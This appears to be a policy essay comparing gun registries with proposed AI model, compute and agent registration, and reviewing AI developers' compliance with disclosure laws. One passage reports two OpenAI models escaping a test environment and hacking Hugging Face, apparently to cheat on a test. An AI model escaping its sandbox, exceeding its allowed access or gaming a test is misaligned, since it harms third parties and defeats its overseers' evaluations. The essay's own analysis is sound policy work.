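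The denominator, the number of licence holders, is also shrinking. It was about 12,000 lower in June 2026 than in August 2024, and the rate would be 60% if it had stayed the same. The authority describes the decline as a long-term trend and cites age, health and economic pressure, but some people may have given up their licences to avoid the registry. People without a licence must sell or hand over their guns. The authority contacts them soon after their licence expires, but it has said that most of them are not on the registry, so it cannot be certain what they own. Anyone who secretly keeps a rifle is no longer counted in either the numerator or the denominator.

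A registered owner can also leave a gun off the list. Suppose he has five rifles worth NZ$1,000 each, and losing his licence would cost him NZ$5,000. If he buys ammunition and then ignores every letter, officials will know, and he will almost certainly lose the licence. If he registers four rifles and hides the fifth, he might put the chance of discovery at 2%, for an expected penalty of NZ$100. Hiding it makes sense if he thinks the government is more than 10% likely to confiscate registered rifles. The registry therefore gives him a strong reason to register but a much weaker one to list every gun, and the 63% would be the same whether or not registered owners hid some of their guns.

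The Firearms Safety Authority says staff compare the guns in owners' safes with the registry when owners renew their licences. This check is partial because an owner can keep a gun elsewhere. The entries for about a third of registered guns have needed some correction, and 1.7% were duplicates, often because a gun's owner and the person storing it had both registered it.

The registry does not cover people without licences. The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners (COLFO), a lobby group, says that only 1.9% of the guns police have seized since 2020 appear in import permit records, according to Scoop's *Data Undermining Firearm Registry Was Not Disclosed To Parliament*. COLFO argues this shows the registry is aimed at the wrong people, but many of those guns may be old, and a gun missing from import records could still have come from a licensed owner. In November 2024 police seized two guns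 from a prospective member of the Mongrel Mob gang and traced them through the registry to the licence holder who had supplied them. This worked because the supplier had registered the guns, which a more careful one would not have done.

### Owners' complaints and a new regulator

The government considered scrapping or narrowing the registry while owners were still joining it. Nicole McKee, the minister responsible for gun law, had campaigned to abolish it, according to the NZ Herald. Inside Government's *Firearms Registry review begins* reported that she ordered a review in 2024, saying that owners found registration difficult and worried about privacy. Even so, the share of owners on the registry rose from 24% in August to 32% in January, above the 25% that officials had forecast for June 2025. Doubts about the registry's future may have slowed this growth.

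The Ministry of Justice's review, published in May 2025, concluded that the registry should continue. It found early signs that the registry improved public safety and judged its data security adequate. RNZ (2025) reported that McKee called one finding, that preventing two deaths a year would justify the registry, "speculative and unsupported by evidence". The registry costs an estimated NZ$8.5 million a year to run, or about NZ$39 per licence holder. The review calculated how many lives the registry would have to save to justify that cost, but the calculation is not evidence that it saves them.

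COLFO's main complaint is about data security. Respondents to its survey rated their trust in the police to protect registry data at 1.3 out of 10, according to Scoop's *Firearm Registry Is An “Expensive Illusion" Of Safety*. The same article cites police figures showing that privacy breaches of all kinds rose from 281 to 492 in the year after the registry opened, and says many involved the registry but gives no number. Responding to another COLFO survey, the Firearms Safety Authority (2026) said the group's members make up less than 5% of licence holders. By contrast, a campaign group claims in Scoop's *Gun Control NZ Congratulate National And NZ First Cabinet Ministers* that more than half of gun owners support the registry. These sources don't establish what the typical owner thinks, and owners who dislike the registry may still register to keep their licences.

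On 23 September 2026 a new regulator, Firearms Safety and Education New Zealand, took over licensing and the registry from the police. McKee argued in the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) that people are more likely to comply and provide useful information when they trust the regulator. The new law also stops the regulator from adding information to the registry that regulations do not require, according to the New Zealand Government's *Better firearm laws locked and loaded* (2026).

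These changes may make owners more comfortable, but they do little about the fear of confiscation. The new body is legally part of the police department and uses its computer systems. Officers can still check whether someone keeps guns at a particular address, according to 1News' *Nicole McKee reveals gun laws shake-up* (2025). The registry reached 63% before the handover, so that figure is not the new regulator's doing. Any later increase will be hard to attribute to trust, because the 2028 deadline will also be approaching.

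### Why New Zealand did better than New York

Only a few percent of New York's estimated assault weapon owners had registered by the 15-month deadline. New Zealand's owners had more time, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because 24% of them had registered after 14 months, even though most could have waited nearly four more years. The extra time does explain much of the increase from 24% to 63%, so people should be cautious about judging a register by its first year.

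Another possible explanation is that most of the guns are unlikely to be banned. Nearly 89% of the items on the registry in May 2025 were ordinary ones, such as hunting rifles and shotguns. New Zealand had banned most semi-automatic guns in 2019 and paid owners to hand them in, so the registry did not arrive alongside a new ban. The buyback might have made owners more suspicious, but it also removed many of the guns whose owners had most to fear. Still, West Germany's general register of 1972 did badly without a ban, so keeping guns legal is not enough to make a register work.

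New Zealand's owners were also already licensed, so officials had their addresses and could take away their right to own any gun. But licensing is not enough either. Illinois licenses gun owners too, yet probably fewer than one in ten of those with a banned weapon had registered it by the deadline. Illinois officials could not tell whether a cardholder who had not registered was breaking the law or just had no banned weapon. In New Zealand every licence holder must eventually file something, even if only to declare that they have no guns, so officials can see who has not filed.

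That requirement, combined with the threat to the licence, is probably the most important difference. But the evidence comes from only one country, whose registry also had a free online form, harmless-looking content, a long deadline and persistent reminders. The regulator could learn more by publishing separate registration rates for owners of pistols and other restricted guns. If these owners registered as readily as hunters after an event that triggers registration, fear of a ban would look less important.

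### Checks on AI models, computers and agents

Officials know the names of the large AI developers, as New Zealand knew its licence holders, but they do not know what models each developer has. New York's register will not include that information, because it lists companies rather than models. Three kinds of proposal would have other businesses do some of the checking.

| What must be registered | Who checks | What they check | What happens without registration |
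|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI models | Businesses that use or resell them | A public database or digital certificate | They may not use the model |
| Customers training large models | Cloud companies and chip sellers | A registration number before a very large order | They refuse or report the order |
| AI agents | Organisations the agent deals with | Who is legally responsible for the agent, and whether its authority is current | They refuse it access |

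### Customers who use only registered models

Hadfield and colleagues' 2023 proposal for a national registry would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered large model or use its services. Customers could then ask developers for proof of registration. For this proof, McKernon and colleagues proposed giving each registered model a number in a searchable public database and its developer a certificate to display, similar to the one behind the padlock in a web browser. They compare the duty to check registration with two existing duties in the United States. Pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug, and employers must check that a new worker may legally work.

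A business that used an unregistered model would risk a fine based on the scale of its use and, for a large organisation, its turnover. McKernon and colleagues do not think ordinary users are worth prosecuting. They would focus on companies that build models into phones, search engines and other software, and would give them 6 to 12 months to learn the rules.

The checks could cost much more than registration. If a million businesses each spent four hours a year checking their AI products, at $50 an hour, they would spend $200 million to enforce a register of perhaps ten developers. Making app stores and large software suppliers responsible for the checks would be cheaper, since each could check a model once for all its customers.

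If a model is missing from the database, a customer cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or the model is too small to need registration, because the customer has no way to count its training operations. Illinois has the same problem interpreting missing registrations. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. The register could also list models whose developers have declared them below the threshold, similar to New Zealand's declaration of no guns. That would make false claims easier to punish but add paperwork for small developers.

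Free downloads are the most obvious weakness. There is no seller to give a guarantee, and a foreign developer may have no office in the country and no interest in registering. The duty would still apply to a domestic company that ran the model. A large company would probably comply, because its lawyers would worry about fines and an employee could report it. But it might have to give up a cheap and useful model because the developer had not registered it. The law could let the company register the model itself, much as European importers register chemicals that they did not make. The company might not know how the model was trained, so officials would have to accept an incomplete entry or ban many models. Individuals and small firms could ignore the rule with little risk.

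Customer checks don't cover a model that a developer uses only in-house, because it has no customers. They also make removal from the register a heavier penalty. Hadfield and colleagues would remove developers from the register for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. If nobody may use an unregistered model, removal takes the developer's model off the market, as revoking a licence would. Developers that fear later misuse of the register would then have more to fear. Rules can address this fear by defining the grounds for removal narrowly and letting developers appeal before their customers have to stop using the model.

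### Cloud and chip suppliers

In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of their large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. A supplier that already checked its customers' identities could easily ask for a registration number too.

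Suppliers can measure how many chip-hours customers order better than they can see how customers use them. At the chip speed used earlier, reaching New York's threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours. A supplier might have to ask for a registration number once a customer ordered 7 million chip-hours in a year, worth about $14 million. A developer would then need at least ten suppliers to reach the threshold without being asked for a number, and splitting a training run among ten companies' data centres would be slow and awkward. Even a $10,000 check would cost less than 0.1% of an order that size. Customers who rented the chips only to run existing models would declare that they were not training one.

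A developer could still rent computing power from a foreign supplier that did not have to check its customers' registration. Because so few companies make the best chips, a government could require foreign data centres to make the same checks as a condition of buying them. This condition would be harder to enforce after the sale, and China's Huawei, which makes its own AI chips, would have no reason to cooperate.

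Developers that own their computers are a bigger gap. xAI buys chips for its own data centre, so a chip seller could check its registration, but Google designs its own AI chips and uses them in its own buildings. A government would have to put the duty directly on Google, which would at least be easy to find.

New Zealand's ammunition rule suggests a milder design for companies that buy chips. The seller would report a very large order instead of refusing it, and the buyer would have 30 days to declare every large model it was training or using. This could cover in-house models that customer checks miss, and a mistake by the seller would not stop anyone's work. As with the gun registry, officials would know that a company had to file, but not whether it had left a model out.

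### Registering AI agents

An AI agent chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose registering agents and tying each to at least one identified person or company. They argue that existing technical systems can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for what it does. Under their proposal, organisations would admit only registered agents, and an agent's authority could be revoked.

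A bank would check such an agent's registration before letting it move money, and would turn it away even if the responsible company had withdrawn the agent's authority only that morning. An unregistered agent could not do its job, so registration would bring a large and immediate benefit, unlike a CB radio licence.

The burden of registration depends on what counts as one agent. A company might start 10,000 agents for a single project. If each needed a one-minute form, registering them all would take 167 hours. The company could instead register once and automatically issue numbered credentials to its agents, as an American drone owner uses one registration number for several aircraft. Each credential would need a secure digital key so that an unregistered agent couldn't pass as registered by copying another agent's number.

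Registering agents should be easier now than after millions are in use. It should also be easier than registering guns, because guns last for decades, while a business can replace an old agent with a registered one in minutes. But Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already have agents running without official approval, often without their directors' knowledge. A registration check at the bank will not detect an agent that only edits files inside the company, so the company would have to check its own systems, which it has good reason to do anyway.

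Someone who runs a freely downloaded model at home can also have it use a website as if it were a person. A website that allows anonymous visitors cannot reliably demand a registration number from an agent posing as a human. Checking registration numbers should work best where people already have to identify themselves, such as at banks. Foreign agents would need either local registration or an agreement between countries to accept each other's registers. Without such an agreement, a shop would have to either refuse agents that lack a local number and lose foreign customers, or accept any foreign number and trust registers it knew nothing about.

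## How AI developers have complied with disclosure rules so far

CB users, gun owners and drone hobbyists were mostly private individuals, but AI disclosure laws apply to companies. Companies might be expected to obey more often because they keep records, employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. Several AI laws have been in force long enough to check whether they do. Large AI developers have generally published the documents these laws require, but the documents often contain little information (*thin compliance*).

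### New York City's hiring software law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools. They must commission a yearly audit of the tool for race and sex bias, post a summary of the audit on their websites, and tell applicants about the tool. The law binds employers rather than AI developers, but researchers have studied compliance with it more closely than with any other AI disclosure rule.

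For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits and notices in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. After checking the students' finds and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

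About 5% of the 267 employers posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of them had to post one. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies with the same software can reach different answers. The 14 audits posted would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the employers used a tool that the law covers, but only 7% if 200 did.

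Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for a missing document, some innocent and some not. For example, the employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit it has decided not to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, which is lawful avoidance.

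Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Each audit reports an *impact ratio*, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

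The law gives an employer with a bad audit little reason to publish it. Suppose the ratio is 0.7, and the employer's lawyers think publication would add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case. The expected loss from publishing (qL in the decision rule) is $1 million. The maximum fine for a single year-long violation is $547,500, so hiding the audit would be cheaper even if the city were certain to impose the fine.

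The city was unlikely to notice violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's review of the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

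Published audits may also reveal little about bias. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for them and had found 116 by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, so a tool that seemed to pass could have failed if the missing applicants had fared badly. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so outsiders could not compare them.

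### California's first year

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state will not publish its first anonymized yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. For now, evidence about compliance comes from journalists, watchdogs and academics.

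The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said that it had no definitive test of that kind of independence and relied on substitutes.

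It is impossible to say whether OpenAI broke the law, because the accusation rests on public documents and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. But the dispute shows how a company can benefit from vague promises. OpenAI would have had no defence if it had written "high cybersecurity risk triggers these safeguards, whatever the model's autonomy".

In a more serious incident in July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, which was good behaviour, although Hugging Face could have made it public if OpenAI had not.

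In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena demanding evidence from OpenAI, as part of a formal investigation that had begun by August (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta said his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). An investigation does not establish that either company broke a rule.

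*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors (2026), describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check the claims. It concludes that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined the state's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

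### Changes that developers did not announce

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, many before any law required it. Developers also revise these frameworks, and California requires large developers to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined whether readers could learn what had changed by reading the company's own account.

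Zhu traced individual commitments from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty or how binding it was. The eight revisions that came with some explanation contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 140 of these and did not mention 118. They mentioned the other 134 only vaguely, for example by saying that safeguards were now less prescriptive without saying which ones. Readers therefore could not properly identify 64% of the changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as enough.

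The table shows the revisions published after California's law took effect.

| Developer | Material changes | Clearly announced | Vaguely announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver (South Korea) | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| xAI | 44 | No account found | No account found | No account found |

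Companies did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that accelerate AI research originally gave a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example. The company later referred only to "historical rates", but its announcement said that it had sharpened its thresholds.

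Most of this is probably lawful, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing every promise it has loosened. The legality of xAI's June 2026 revision is more doubtful, since Zhu found no explanation for it. If the law covered that revision and xAI published no justification anywhere, the company broke the 30-day rule, though Zhu does not accuse it of doing so.

An unusual weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The other coders were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. Claude's coding does not seem to have favored Anthropic, because readers could not properly identify 67% of the changes in the company's 2026 revision. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether an announcement was clear or vague, but rarely on whether the company had mentioned a change at all, so the 30% figure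 is more reliable than the 64% figure.

The law has not obviously made companies more open. Readers could not properly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before 2026, and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide much of this information with little effort. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

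### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No major Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories.

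Meta broke no law by refusing to sign the code. It still has to obey the act, but it must show that it does so in some other way and can expect more questions from officials. Signing commits a company to follow the code but doesn't show that it has. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office each update to their safety framework, with an explanation of how and why it changed. The public may never see that explanation, so xAI could have met this requirement for its June revision without explaining the changes to anyone else.

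Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel developers to cooperate, but it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It may use its formal powers if those talks fail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes those powers as escalating steps, starting with a request for documents, much like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The article argues that the office's first months of enforcement will determine whether developers take the code seriously.

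This approach may well get problems fixed, but it leaves outsiders with almost no evidence about compliance, because they can't tell from an absence of fines whether developers are obeying, negotiating or stalling. Some older models also do not have to comply yet, because developers have until August 2027 to update those that were on the market before August 2025.

The Commission has acted more openly under another law, opening a formal investigation in January 2026 into X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the investigation was opened under the Digital Services Act, so it provides little evidence of compliance with the AI Act's duties on models.

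### China's filings

China has the longest official list. The Cyberspace Administration announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing procedure by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Hundreds of providers were therefore willing to go through a demanding review, but the compliance rate can't be calculated from these totals because the regulator has published no estimate of how many services should have filed.

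Officials have also acted against services that skipped the procedure. In 2024, regulators in Chongqing ordered a local website to stop offering access to ChatGPT, which it had been doing without a filing. The Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against AI misuse in April 2025 and said in June that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign targeted missing filings, but also tools for faking voices and removing people's clothes in photographs, and the regulator did not say how many products fell into each group.

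These figures all come from the regulator, which wants to appear effective, but they are consistent with what the decision rule predicts. A large Chinese company has a strong reason to file, because officials would notice any chatbot it offered to the public and could shut it down. A small website that resells someone else's model is more likely to go unnoticed.

### xAI's challenge in California

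The best-known lawsuit by an AI developer against a disclosure law challenges a different California act, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company also argued that the law forced it to speak.

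In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The judge faulted xAI for relying on generalisations and hypothetical examples instead of showing how the law would harm it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (quoted in Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

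The appeal was still pending on 22 July, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief in support of public disclosure. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling before the end of the year. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply.

AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of training data, and *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest. But a developer may fear that even a modest summary could lead to lawsuits, for example from publishers if it reveals the use of pirated books. California's penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer might therefore rationally break the disclosure law to avoid heavier liability under copyright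 or privacy law. Employers face the same choice when a bias audit has bad results.

Because xAI lost its request for an injunction, it still has to publish the summary while it waits for the Ninth Circuit.

### Sorting the evidence

| Conduct | Category | Who judged it, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety frameworks | Compliance | Zhu, from the published documents |
| Developers announce changes vaguely or not at all | Thin compliance | Zhu and AI coders, by comparing versions |
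| xAI revises its framework without a public explanation | Possible breach | Zhu, who found no explanation; no legal finding |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards | Disputed | The Midas Project, from public documents; OpenAI denies a breach |
| Employers post bias audits with missing data | Thin compliance | Gerchick and colleagues, from 116 audits |
| Employers pay for a bias audit and withhold it | Probable evasion | Auditors, in research interviews |
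| Meta declines the EU's code | Open refusal, but of a voluntary code | Meta's own statement |
| Chinese providers file before launch | Compliance | The Chinese regulator's counts |
| Websites in China offer chatbots without a filing | Evasion | Chinese regulators, from their own inspections |
| xAI challenges AB 2013 | Litigation | Court records |

The strongest evidence of evasion concerns employers and small websites, not frontier developers. This might be because frontier developers are more law-abiding, or because what they could hide, such as internal test results, is harder for outsiders to discover.

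### Does visibility make companies comply?

One reason to expect large developers to comply is that many people are watching them. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its promises within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, because OpenAI had published both those promises and a safety report on the model. Unlicensed CB radio users never faced that kind of scrutiny. A company also has employees who may report it, investors who dislike surprises and customers who can leave.

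*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses in-house, since nobody outside can check. It still argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can use their written reports as evidence if a claim later proves false. This is plausible for outright lies, but the prospect of such use gives a careful lawyer just as much reason to keep the report vague.

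Local Law 144 shows the risk of relying on reputation to enforce disclosure rules. Fortune 500 companies are highly visible and care a great deal about seeming fair to job applicants, yet few have posted a bias audit. Some weren't required to, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones were, so the companies that broke the law risked little embarrassment. Reputation can deter a company only when people can see that it has broken a rule. That should usually be possible with New York's short public register, but not with a quarterly risk summary that only DIGIT receives.

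### Companies that help to write the rules

Companies can also avoid a burden by changing the law. California's SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In Europe, the heads of more than forty companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. Mistral also signed the Code of Practice that summer, promising to obey one part of the law while campaigning against another. The EU later delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

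Canadian gun owners campaigned against the long-gun registry for years before Parliament abolished it, but a single owner gains little from lobbying and needs an association to represent him. If a weaker rule would save an AI developer $5 million a year, the company can spend $1 million on lobbying by itself and still save money in the first year. A high compliance rate among such companies may partly reflect how little the final rule requires.

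Large companies sometimes want more regulation. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, warning Governor Gavin Newsom about the burden on smaller companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." But in August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

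Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that such rules could protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals, but that they might also be necessary. Both can be true, because the proposal would have covered the kind of failure that SB 53 missed, and OpenAI had already paid for many of the safeguards.

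### Can officials check what companies file?

In 2024, before most of these laws took effect, Neel Guha and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible ways to regulate AI. In their essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they warned that even if companies obey a rule, it may not address the harm that prompted it, or it may serve one goal at the expense of another, as when openness about training data conflicts with privacy or trade secrets. They also doubted that agencies had the expertise and agreed standards to decide whom a rule should cover and whether a company had met it.

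Experience with Local Law 144 supports much of this. The city left employers to decide whether the law covered them, and its inspectors missed problems that the Comptroller's staff found in the same documents. The xAI lawsuit illustrates the conflict between openness and trade secrets. California's experience is less conclusive because the state has had less than a year to enforce its law and has begun at least one serious investigation.

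Guha and colleagues were more hopeful about requiring companies to report harmful incidents, since officials would learn about risks they had not foreseen. SB 53 requires such reports, but its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face hack. A wider definition would bring in more reports, and officials would need enough staff to read them.
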